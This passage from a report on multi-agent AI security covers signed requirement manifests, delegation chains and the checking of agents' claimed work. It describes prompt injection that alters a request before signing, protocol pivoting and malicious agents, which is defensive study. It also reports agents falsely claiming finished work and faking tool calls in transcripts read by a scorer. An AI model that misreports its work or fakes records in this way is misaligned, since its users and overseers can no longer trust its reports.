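A shorter version of the experiment tested two somewhat larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b. The signed manifest again allowed no unsafe decisions when a relay altered a requirement, compared with 83.3% and 100% for the structured handoff. Without an attack, the manifest did slightly worse than the structured handoff, at 11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b. These models rarely broke a requirement even without the manifest, so it mostly added new ways to fail. For example, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest in 8 of 36 tasks. For an agent that already follows its instructions well, the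 only reason to use signing is to protect against tampering.

A language model also judged the same decisions as the code, without affecting the outcome. The code flagged 78.7% of 61 wrong decisions by Qwen3-8B under the last two of the three attacks, and the language model flagged 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the language model's. The other two models made too few wrong decisions for a useful comparison. A stronger checking model might do as well as the code, but it would have the same difficulty with an altered handoff. When a relay had changed the requirement and a language model's judgment determined the outcome, 83.3% of gpt-oss-20b's decisions were unsafe, which was no better than with no check.

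To find the source of the remaining failures, Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's manifests with correct ones. Unsafe decisions fell to zero in all five original conditions, and the share of correct decisions when there was no attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. The model's own manifests had contained 85.1% of the real requirements, and its most common mistake was listing a preference as mandatory.

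### Injection before the signature

The follow-up attacked that weak point. The researchers added one line to the request before the orchestrator read it. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it or said to omit it. The check on quotations did not help, because the added line was part of the text that the quotations had to match.

Unsafe decisions with a signed manifest rose in all three models. In each of those decisions, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it. The researchers then wrote checks to run between extraction and signing, and applied them to the recorded runs.

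| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions, no attack | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe decisions, injection | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe decisions, injection, with the checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest requests that the checks refused | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Correct decisions on honest requests, without the checks | 43.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| Correct decisions on honest requests, with the checks | 35.4% | 61.1% | 77.8% |

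A simple completeness check caught all 76 unsafe decisions under injection. It looks for words of obligation in the request, such as "must" or "never", and blocks signing if no valid item in the manifest covers the sentence. Another check looks at whether an item comes from the user's own text or from forwarded material, but everything it rejected was also rejected by at least one other check.

Only 4 of the 22 honest requests that the checks refused for Qwen3-8B deprived the user of a correct result. Of the others, 7 would have led to unsafe decisions and 11 had already ended without a decision. Still, this may not reassure a company that has to explain to staff why the system refused nearly half of their legitimate requests.

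Chen and colleagues stress that the zeros are a best case. The injected lines followed three fixed templates, and the researchers drew part of the checks' word list from those templates. An attacker who knew the list could choose other words. The checks also don't confirm that a number in a rule matches the quoted text, so a manifest could quote "Don't spend more than $400" beside a limit of $900.

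The rest of the study has similar limits. Its three main models are small, and the only commercial model tested, a low-cost version of GPT-5.6, ran on 12 tasks, where injection raised unsafe decisions from 8.3% to 75.0%. Real requirements, such as "a hotel that suits my mother", are often harder to express as rules than settings with two or three values. Every attack also followed a script. Stronger models would probably extract requirements more accurately, but it is less clear whether they would also resist the injected line, because gemma-4-12b made the most correct decisions of the three main models with a signed manifest and no attack, yet was the most easily misled when attacked.

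### Letting the user check before signing

The obvious solution is to show the user the list and sign it only after they approve it. Chen and colleagues recommend this for requirements that authorise something irreversible, with each item shown next to its quotation, but they didn't test it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* already includes a version for purchases made in the user's absence. The agent must repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and the user approves this with a fingerprint or a similar check. A merchant that is unsure can also bring the user back to confirm.

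This is the only protection discussed here that involves the user, who knows what they wanted, so it could catch an honest misreading as well as an attack. It is also better timed than asking about each purchase, because one approval can cover a whole job. If the other agents receive the signed list unchanged, nobody has to ask the user again at every handover. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a relay that shortened messages damaged only 2.1% of signed manifests, but it had been instructed to preserve the format.

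In a list, a wrong item is much easier to spot than a missing one. A user whose limit was $400 will probably object to "at most $900", but may not notice that "refundable" is missing from "at most $400, San Francisco to New York", because everything on the screen is correct. It would help to show the original request beside the list and have ordinary code mark any sentence that no item covers. The completeness check could then prompt the user instead of refusing, which might recover some of the lost requests.

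The user also has to understand what an item permits. The buyer of the $50 camera saw the $80 ceiling and approved it because the explanation sounded reasonable. So when the user has already given a number, a fixed rule seems safer than asking for approval. Software can automatically reject an $80 limit on a $50 request.

The burden of confirmation depends on how many manifests people have to read. Reading two lines before buying a flight takes a few seconds, but an accounts department whose agents prepare hundreds of payments a day would have to employ people just to read manifests. It could require confirmation only for new payees and unusually large sums, and accept that an occasional wrong instruction among the other payments will go out with a valid signature.

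## Tracing authority through a chain of delegation

When a wrong payment goes out, the accounts department has to find out who authorised it. This is hard if the instruction passed through several agents, because the payment system may have recorded only the last one.

In the flight order, the booking agent logs in to the payment agent with an access token. The token shows that the caller is the booking agent and that it may charge cards. It usually doesn't show which user wanted the flight, that the request came through the planning agent, or which trip the charge is for.

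The agents could pass the user's own token along the chain instead. The payment agent could then identify whose money it was spending, but every agent along the way could use the token for something else. Lotfi and colleagues raise this danger for A2A and warn that a compromised agent in the middle could collect more credentials with each new job.

An agent can prove who it is and still lack authority for a particular request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, found few documented deployments that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. Signed requests also seem to be rare. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a survey in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

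### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that somebody misleads into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory. A user told it to put some output in a file there that happened to hold billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the records.

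Agents easily end up in this position because they act with a user's permissions on text that strangers wrote. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) points out that a malicious MCP server can steer an agent using only correctly formatted responses. According to *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), careful server programming can't fully prevent this, because MCP itself mixes data with instructions.

A misled agent can do more damage if it has broad permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that MCP requires the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but provides no way to limit that consent to particular details or withdraw it later. A user who lets an agent list files may also have let it delete them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends checking authority at its source, giving each token an explicit scope, and granting only the necessary permissions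 at each delegation. These measures limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't stop anyone from misleading it.

### Protocol pivoting

*Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, describes how this confusion can cross from one protocol to another. Attackers gain influence through one protocol, then use the trust between agents to reach something available only through another. For instance, if a doctored fare page leads the booking agent to send an improper request, the payment agent sees a request from a partner, not from the stranger who wrote the page. Antipov notes in an October 2026 Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, that the recipient may check such a request less strictly than outside input.

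That report followed an update from Mohiuddin. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after Mohiuddin reported it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets whoever steers an agent choose which addresses the server contacts, including internal ones. Google's version had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake, and treated the fixes as confirmation.

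The fixes are good evidence that the mistake is common, but weaker evidence for pivoting, because each one changed how a single server handles addresses. None concerned a request that gained authority by passing between agents.

One can also dispute whether pivoting is a new kind of flaw. The preprint calls it "a new attack class" and argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. Zheng and colleagues found 30 failures that appeared only when protocols were combined, which supports that argument. But request forgery is an old problem, and so is using one compromised system to reach the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* already treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority.

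Mohiuddin's wording became more modest within weeks. A June Internet-Draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), calls pivoting a "lateral-movement pattern" and acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP. (Syed is Mohiuddin, with the names in a different order.) It seems most accurate to call pivoting a confused deputy that spans several protocols. With either label, the payment agent has to check what the user authorised instead of relying on its trust in the booking agent.

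### A three-hop chain for the flight

Suppose the user allows the planning agent to spend up to $400 on a refundable flight, and the booking agent finds one for $380. The order then needs three grants of authority.

| Grant | Who signs it | Permitted actions | Limit | Expiry | Further grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to planning agent | User | Search, book, charge | $400 | 20:00 | 2 |
| Planning agent to booking agent | Planning agent | Search, book, charge | $400 | 18:30 | 1 |
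| Booking agent to payment agent | Booking agent | Charge | $380 | 18:10 | 0 |

These grants follow the rule of attenuation, under which each delegation may narrow the authority it received but not widen it. If *A* is the set of permitted actions, *L* the spending limit, *E* the expiry time and *n* the number of further grants, every step from grant *i* to the next must satisfy

*A*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ᵢ,  *L*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *L*ᵢ,  *E*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *E*ᵢ,  *n*ᵢ₊₁ < *n*ᵢ

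An agent may add conditions, such as a single permitted payee, but may not drop "refundable". The booking agent would sign a record like this one:

```
{"actions":["charge"],
 "expires":"2026-12-05T18:10:00Z",
 "further_grants":0,
 "limit_usd":380,
 "parent_sha256":"c3f0...71de",
 "recipient":"payment.example",
 "refundable":true,
 "sender":"booking.example",
 "task":"trip-204"}
```

The digest identifies the planning agent's grant, which in turn contains the digest of the user's. The payment agent receives all three grants. Before charging the card, its software checks the signatures, confirms that the recipient of each grant signed the next one, and compares the limits. If the booking agent writes $900, its signature will be valid, but the software will reject the grant because the planning agent passed on only $400. The user doesn't have to know in advance that a payment agent will take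 part. (AP2's open mandates, which set limits and name the planning agent's key, apply the same idea to payments.)

Attenuation limits each grant but not the total across several grants. The booking agent could authorize two payment agents to spend $380 each, and both grants would stay below the $400 limit even though they total $760. Preventing this requires a component that handles both charges, such as the user's wallet, to keep a running total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists bounds on aggregation among the field's main unresolved problems.

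### OAuth token exchange

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard, lets an agent exchange one token for another at an authorisation server. The booking agent could exchange the token it received for a new one for the payment agent. The new token can name the user, identify the booking agent as acting for that user, and carry narrower permissions. It can also list earlier agents, but under the standard a service must not base access decisions on those entries.

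The payment agent can conclude that the server vouched for this user and this agent. It has no signature from the user or the agent, so it depends on the server to have applied the rules correctly. Dalugoda also points out that each exchange needs a running, reachable server and produces a new token instead of extending one record of the whole chain.

### HDP's signed hops

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP), published in March 2026, keeps the history in a single token. The token starts with the user's identity, a session identifier, an expiry time and a scope. The scope includes a plain-language purpose and can include the permitted tools and a maximum number of handovers. The issuer signs all of this. Each handover then adds an entry, called a hop, that names the agent and summarises its action. With *s*₀ as the issuer's original signature, the signature on hop *n* is

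*s*ₙ = Sign(*sk*, C(*s*₀, *hop*₁, …, *hop*ₙ))

where the earlier hops include their own signatures. A change to any hop therefore invalidates its signature and all later ones.

A recipient checks seven things: the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the hops, the hops' signatures, the number of hops and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can run the checks without a network connection.

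In version 0.1, every signature in the chain uses the issuer's key, so a valid hop shows only that somebody with that key recorded it, not that the named agent agreed to it. If the issuer gives its agents the key to sign with, any of them could invent an entry in another's name. Dalugoda plans separate keys for version 0.2. No later signature covers the last hop, so somebody could also remove it and the shorter chain would still pass verification.

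HDP also leaves enforcement to each application, which has to decide whether an action fits the user's scope. That scope stays the same from hop to hop. If the scope is "book a refundable flight" and the agent buys a nonrefundable one, the token records what the user wanted but doesn't stop the purchase.

### Invocation-bound tokens

An invocation-bound token permits one particular call, such as a $380 charge by the travel company for trip-204. An agent that keeps the token can't use it for another trip or a higher fare. The token therefore protects better against a confused deputy than a general permission to charge cards, but somebody has to issue a new one for every call.

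The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash proposed in 2026, belongs to this family. As Liu and Yu describe it, AIP uses permission-carrying tokens that agents can extend but not shorten. An agent can also sign a hash of its final result, which connects the permission to what the agent returned. But that signature is optional, and it comes from the agent itself rather than from separate software that observes what it releases.

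### SIGNED-DAG

After something has gone wrong, Liu and Yu's own design, SIGNED-DAG, shows which operator released a particular output and whether both operators agreed to the handover behind it. DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way links without loops, which allows a job to branch and come together again.

For each output, the operator's software signs a receipt containing the output's hash, the operator's name, the creation and expiry times, a one-time value, the parent record and the number of steps back to the start. When one operator hands work to another, both also sign a description of the handover:

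*e* = C(*label*, H(*parent record*), *child record*)

Sign(*sk*_parent, *e*) and Sign(*sk*_child, *e*)

The label prevents anyone from reusing these signatures in a different protocol. If the planning agent hands work to the booking agent, the planning agent's operator is the parent and the travel company is the child.

Many simpler designs need only the child's signature and a hash of the parent's record. This fails if somebody steals the child's key, because the thief can then hash any publicly visible parent record and sign a claim that the parent ordered the work.

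| Stolen key | What the thief claims | Child's signature only | SIGNED-DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company's | The planning agent ordered a $900 ticket | Accepted | Rejected |
| Travel company's | Its own agents did something different | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both operators' | One handed work to the other | Accepted | Accepted |

The threat model allows for hostile models, tools and networks. It assumes that the operator's software reports outputs faithfully, that a trusted registry admits only legitimate operators, and that the verifier works correctly.

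Liu and Yu tested the verifier on 27,000 altered chains, and it accepted none of them. The alterations included inserting false records, removing a record from the middle of a chain, moving a record between chains, changing an earlier record after later ones existed, and creating more children than the parent allowed. The two designs that need only the child's signature did equally well, because no keys were stolen in these tests. The tests therefore show that the software applies its rules, but the argument for SIGNED-DAG depends on the stolen-key analysis.

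SIGNED-DAG added little overhead. In a local test with A2A, MCP and a language model, 30 tasks took an average of 813.1 milliseconds with SIGNED-DAG and 770.8 without any evidence, a difference of 5.5%. Tasks with a simpler single-signature chain were slower, averaging 826.2 milliseconds, so some of the difference is probably noise. Across three cloud servers, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, but these times exclude encrypted connections and the key-storage services that a company would normally use.

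The larger drawback may be lower reliability, because the parent's operator has to be online to sign each handover, and the delegation fails if the operator refuses or takes too long. Companies can avoid this by using the simpler chain inside their own systems.

### Verified Execution Trace

Agents sometimes decide for themselves which part of a job to do and who should get the rest, so nobody sees the whole job. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm one malicious agent could do in such a system and whether an auditor could identify it afterwards.

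Researchers gave groups of four agents puzzles whose clues were spread among the group. One agent, chosen at random, was malicious. The researchers tried 13 attacks, of which five corrupted the answer or the task, four wasted time or money, and four extracted private information. With OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, two of the attacks made the group fail every puzzle it would otherwise have solved. Another made the agents read 7.7 times as much text, and one extracted 94% of the relevant past tasks from another agent's memory. These figures cover only runs in which the job reached the malicious agent, which happened about 70% of the time.

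In the proposed protection, Verified Execution Trace, the user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents that may take part. Every agent then signs a message of this form and passes on the whole trace:

*m*ᵢ = (*task ID*, *time*, *i*, *deadline*, *sender*, *receiver*, *result*, *remaining work*, *allowed agents*, H(*m*ᵢ₋₁))

The hash links each message to the one before it. A receiving agent can check only the latest signature or the entire trace. Laws and colleagues recommend checking the entire trace, since the cryptography takes milliseconds while the puzzles took about 45 seconds each with gpt-6.1-sol.

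An auditor repeats the checks after the job. If the trace passes, a language model reads a plain-text version of it and names the suspected agent. The second stage is needed because a malicious agent can sign a false answer that follows every rule of the protocol.

The auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent in 98% of cases. Average precision was 83%, because receiving agents detected four of the attacks during the job, and a broken link always implicates both its sender and its receiver. On the other nine attacks, the language model identified the right agent about 97% of the time, though this fell to 83% when the malicious agent had passed on a false intermediate result. An audit took 3.3 seconds on average. Across seven attacks, the model found the culprit in 96% of cases with the researchers' own instructions, but in only 64% with instructions adapted from earlier work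 on ordinary failures.

The experiment assumed that malicious agents don't collude, that users are honest, and that messages between honest agents arrive unaltered. The auditor's model was also told that an attack had occurred, and it always named a culprit, so the results don't show how often it would blame an honest agent for an ordinary mistake. That could happen often with weaker models, since groups running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B failed 62% of the puzzles with no attacker present.

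### What each design proves

| Design | What a valid record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A server allowed this agent to act for this user | Whether earlier agents agreed |
| HDP 0.1 | The issuer's key recorded this purpose and these handovers | Whether each named agent took part |
| Invocation-bound token | The token's issuer permitted this particular call | Whether the call served the user's purpose |
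| SIGNED-DAG | Both operators signed the handover, and one released this output | Whether the output is correct or within the user's limits |
| Verified Execution Trace | These agents signed these results and handovers in this order | Whether the results are true |

None of the designs replaces the others. A payment agent mainly needs attenuated permissions that it can check before charging the card, but an investigator needs the linked records. SIGNED-DAG and Verified Execution Trace could accompany the three grants in the flight order, though neither enforces a $400 limit. Verified Execution Trace protects the deadline and the list of permitted agents, but each agent describes the remaining work in its own words.

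### How an auditor rebuilds the chain

Suppose the user finds a $900 charge and complains. An auditor collects the grants and handover records from everyone involved and works backwards from the payment:

1. Follow the digest in each record to its parent until reaching the user's signed grant.
2. Check every signature with the key that its owner used at the time.
3. Recompute the digests, and confirm that the recipient of each grant signed the next one.
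4. Compare the number of records with the number that the last one states.
5. Compare the actions, limits and expiry times in each grant with those in its parent.

| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| A digest matches no record that anyone has supplied | Missing link | The agents on either side |
| A signature fails | Forged or damaged record | Sender and receiver |
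| The planning agent's signature is missing from the handover | Invented delegation | The travel company, or a thief with its key |
| Every signature is valid, but a $900 grant follows a $400 one | Widened link | The booking agent, which signed the $900 grant |
| Two different records for the same step have the same signer | Contradictory instructions | The signer |

A widened link is the easiest to attribute because the agent that widened it signed the evidence. The payment agent is also partly responsible, since it should have compared the limits before charging the card.

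A failed signature is harder to attribute, because the sender may have sent a bad record or the receiver may have damaged a good one to make the sender look guilty. Laws and colleagues note that only a third party watching every exchange could tell these apart. They suggest instead keeping a tally of each agent's bad links, because an agent that repeatedly damages records will appear in many of them, while its honest partners' other links will be clean.

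If an agent drops the job, it leaves no bad record to examine. Once the deadline has passed, the auditor asks every agent for the longest trace it has seen. The auditor then suspects the last agent that signed a handover and the one that should have received it. Even a complete chain shows only who was allowed to do what, so the auditor needs receipts for individual actions to establish what the agents did.

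### Stolen keys, collusion, privacy and revocation

A stolen key undermines every design to some extent, because the thief's signatures look genuine until the owner withdraws the key. HDP's threat model excludes this case. SIGNED-DAG limits the damage to what one operator could have claimed about itself. However, a verifier can only block a stolen key locally, and the prototype has no way to notify other verifiers.

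Collusion is a more fundamental problem, because a company that runs both the booking agent and the payment agent can produce both signatures on any handover between them and skip the comparison of limits. It still can't forge the user's grant. The remedy is for an independent party, such as the card network, to check the whole chain before releasing the money.

The records can also expose private information. In Verified Execution Trace, the complete trace travels with the job, so the payment agent would receive everything that earlier agents wrote about the trip. HDP tokens are unencrypted and may contain personal data. An operator can remove the user's details before forwarding a token, but doing so invalidates the original signature. Dalugoda therefore suggests identifying users by codes that mean nothing to outsiders. Agents could also exchange digests and keep the full text for an auditor,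 but the receiving agents couldn't then check the contents themselves.

Revocation is difficult for a related reason. If the user cancels the trip at 18:05, the payment agent still holds a grant that is valid until 18:10. HDP's checks work offline, so a recipient can't find out about the cancellation. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, but Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work. The Intent Provenance Protocol, a rival proposal, requires agents to consult a central registry before every action. That stops a cancelled grant much sooner, but the agents can't work when the registry is down. For a payment, an online check is probably worth the risk of an outage.

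An agent can also misbehave within its authority, for example by booking a $390 seat instead of a $310 one when every grant in the chain allows either. Dalugoda acknowledges that injected text could lead a legitimate agent to add a genuine hop with a misleading summary, and that HDP alone would not detect it. These designs can show whose agent was responsible only after the user has paid for the seat, though that still helps a company decide whose access to withdraw.

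### Where the standards stand

OAuth and its token exchange are finished standards, but the designs that trace a whole chain of agents are not. Dalugoda submitted HDP as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The Intent Provenance Protocol is another draft, and the two don't work together. In May 2026, Kuehlewind and Birkholz submitted a broader draft on auditing delegation and interactions between agents. Liu and Yu describe it as a framework that could use their own evidence as input.

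Individuals can submit their own drafts to the IETF, so a draft doesn't imply that the IETF supports it. Syed's draft on MCP security, for instance, was an individual submission outside any of the IETF's publication streams, and its six-month term ended on 3 December 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also asked for comments in February 2026 on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for AI agents, but a concept paper sets no requirements.

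For now, a travel company that wants traceable delegation has to choose a design and persuade every partner to use it. This would be easier if A2A adopted Lotfi and colleagues' signed record of the user and agents as a core field or a standard extension.

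## Checking what an agent says it has done

A delegation record can show that the planning agent asked the booking agent to book a ticket, and a signed status update can show that the booking agent reported the job as completed. Both records can be genuine even if no ticket exists, so the planning agent also needs evidence of the booking itself.

### How often agents report work they haven't done

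No published study seems to measure how often one company's agent falsely reports to another company's agent that it has completed a task. The closest figures from 2026 mostly concern agents' reports to users.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The researchers chose jobs that demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in easier work.

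When the researchers required six of the models to split the work among subagents, the models completed more reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading. A main agent can also repeat a subagent's false report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

False reports are common in ordinary use too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. An agent that resumes the work in a new session often has little information besides the report.

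Agents seem to falsely claim success less often when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents in simulated customer service claimed success on tasks they had failed. They did so in 45% of failed tasks for an airline and 47% for a shop, but only 3% for a telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only the telecom setting allowed this check, so something else about its tasks may explain the difference.

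Agents also make the opposite mistake of reporting finished work as unfinished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested models that had to label each reply with the stage the task had reached, much as an A2A agent sets a task's state. Once the researchers had removed some stray formatting, GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct mid-task. After the work was finished, only 48.1% were correct, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage.

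*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a game in which one agent told its partner what various targets were worth. Of its 128 reports, 72 (56%) were false. This is the nearest figure for how often one agent falsely tells another that it has finished a task. But the false reports were about the targets' values, and the agent could gain by misleading its partner, so the rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

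### Who wrote the record

The planning agent could ask the booking agent for its log, but the program that wrote the false report may also have written the log. *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) found that agents with logging tools did not produce reliable event logs. Some agents have also falsified records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

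Better evidence comes from a source other than the agent. A separate service can run the agent's tool calls and record the results. If the agent is buying a plane ticket, the airline can sign a receipt for the purchase request it received.

| Evidence | If the booking agent invents a purchase | Who could falsify the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The log may contain the same invention | The agent |
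| A record by a service the agent can't control | The service has no record of a purchase | Whoever runs the service |
| A receipt signed by the airline | The airline has issued no receipt | The airline |

A missing record is informative only if a real purchase would have left one. If the booking agent can buy tickets without going through the recording service, or the airline doesn't always issue receipts, an honest agent may have no record either.

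### A $120 refund, step by step

*PCM* (Ghosh, October 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for attaching independent records to an agent's claims. In the paper's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular server.

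Under PCM, the exchange works as follows:

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the attesting signer, a separate service that holds the keys and applies the company's rules. The signer records its decision.
2. If the rules call for approval, the signer asks Alice and records both the question and her answer.
3. Another program, the executor, runs the tests and reports the result directly to the signer.
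4. The signer adds each record to a log that A can't write to.
5. A drafts its message to B and chooses the records that support its claims. The signer supplies proof that each record is in the log, then signs the message on A's behalf, with the time and a one-time value.
6. B's software checks the signature, the recipient, the freshness and the records before B pays anything.

Agent A never holds a signing key. Alice's approval also produces a signed grant that limits A to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If A asks for $500, B's software rejects the request, whatever A says about it.

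The log is append-only, which means that its operator can add records but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The signer hashes the records, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. For four records with hashes *h*₀ to *h*₃:

*a* = H(*h*₀, *h*₁)

*b* = H(*h*₂, *h*₃)

*root* = H(*a*, *b*)

(The real formula also labels each input, so nobody can pass off a combined hash as a record.) The signer then signs the root and the number of records.

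Suppose the test result is the record with hash *h*₂. A sends B this record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *h*₃ and *a*. B's software hashes the record to get *h*₂, computes *b* and then the root, and compares that root with the signed one. If anyone has changed the record, the roots won't match. B doesn't need to see the rest of the log, and the proof for a log of *n* records contains at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, or 20 for a million records.

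A dishonest signer could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers. Outside witnesses can prevent this by co-signing a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen. PCM makes witnesses optional.

### From a record to a proven claim

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the record supports the claim. PCM therefore has fixed rules for each type of claim, with three possible results.

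| Evidence that the tests passed | Result |
|---|---|
| The executor ran this exact test command, and it succeeded | Proven |
| A ran the tests itself and reported success | Unproven |
| A supplied no record | Unproven |
| The executor ran the command, and it failed | Failed |

B's software rejects the whole message if any claim in it fails a check. If a claim is only unproven, the software marks the message to show this, and B should treat the claim as an unverified statement from A.

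Logging a result that A's own process reports doesn't prove that the result is true. If the tests fail and A tells the signer that they passed, the signer records what A reported. The inclusion proof for that record is valid, but it proves only that A made the statement. The signer therefore labels each result according to who logged in to report it, so A can't upgrade its own report by writing a different label inside it.

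Approvals need a stricter rule because A chooses the names of its own actions. A could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that action "refund-81-approved", and later cite her approval as if it were for the refund. B's software therefore requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the action, the question the signer put to Alice, and her answer. When a refund requires approval, the software also checks that what she approved covers this refund.

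### What PCM caught and missed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real tests, file writes, web requests and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies, which fell into 16 classes. B's software rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). All ten relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five, the tests had passed but failed after a later change to the code. In the other five, A cited a file's first version after writing a second.

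PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. It accepted at least one lie, when the target was none, and it proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had independent evidence, when the target was at least 99%. For the two claims it didn't prove, A had reached the server, but the server responded that the page didn't exist, and the log recorded this as a failed call. PCM met the other two targets. It left all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's word unproven, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message.

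Plain A2A accepted all 712 lies because it cannot check such claims. Ghosh also modelled six protocol setups from their specifications, including A2A with signed cards and AP2, and these accepted between 504 and 712. A combination of three of the checks still accepted 365. The comparison shows that adding signatures doesn't make a report true, but it is somewhat unfair because most of these protocols were built for other purposes. AP2's mandates, for instance, caught most false claims of authority but were not designed to prove that tests had passed.

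The 1.4% rate also probably makes PCM look more reliable than it is. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 lies, including some that cited approval for a smaller refund. Ghosh fixed three of the problems this revealed, added messages to check the fixes, and reran the test on largely the same set. PCM may accept lies that nobody has anticipated more often.

PCM also supports only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. None covers a completed purchase, so in the flight order, the booking agent could prove that it contacted the airline's server but not that the airline issued a ticket. Proof that tests passed can also be worthless if the tests check nothing important, so B has to decide which tests it will accept.

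The sender chooses which records to show, so it can't prove that something did not happen or that a fact still holds. B can reject old evidence and, if it has the file in question, compute the digest itself. Ghosh has designed a fix for a later version that would require the sender to include every record in its run since the event it cites.

### Receipts from the other side of the call

The airline knows better than the booking agent's own company whether it sold a ticket. In Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives an agent's request signs the record. With the proposed protocol, Sello, a purchase would work like this:

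1. The airline checks the agent's access token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The airline sells the ticket or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and response.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it, and publishes it in a public append-only log.
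5. The owner finds the receipt by searching for the token's digest, then checks the signature and inclusion proof and decrypts it.

Other readers of the log can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, so they could work out how often an agent uses a particular airline. They can't see what the agent did or whether it succeeded. The owner sees only digests of the request and response, and needs copies of both to check details such as the fare.

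An owner can notice some omissions by comparing the agent's reports with its receipts. If the agent reports a purchase from an airline that always issues receipts, but there is no receipt, the report is probably false. An action that the agent never mentions, at a service that issues no receipts, is much harder to notice. An empty log could mean the agent did nothing or that it worked elsewhere.

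Figuera proposes that chosen services publish a "heartbeat" receipt at regular intervals, even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a gap would be a sign that somebody was suppressing receipts. Nobody has built this yet, and an agent's operator might be able to block the heartbeats too. The log's operator can also hide receipts by returning only, say, ten of twenty matches in a search, each with a valid proof. The owner can guard against this by searching several logs or downloading a complete one.

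Sello mainly protects an owner against their own agent, which limits its use between companies. If the booking agent buys the ticket with the travel company's token, the airline encrypts the receipt for the travel company, and the user can't read it. The booking agent itself signs the receipt for the planning agent's order, so it could sign a false one. The user could get the airline's receipt directly only if the booking agent bought the ticket with a token that contains the user's key.

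### Choosing between the two

| | PCM | Sello |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The signer, based partly on the executor's reports | The service that received the request |
| Who must be honest | The signer and the executor | The service |
| Who checks it | The agent that receives the message | The calling agent's owner |
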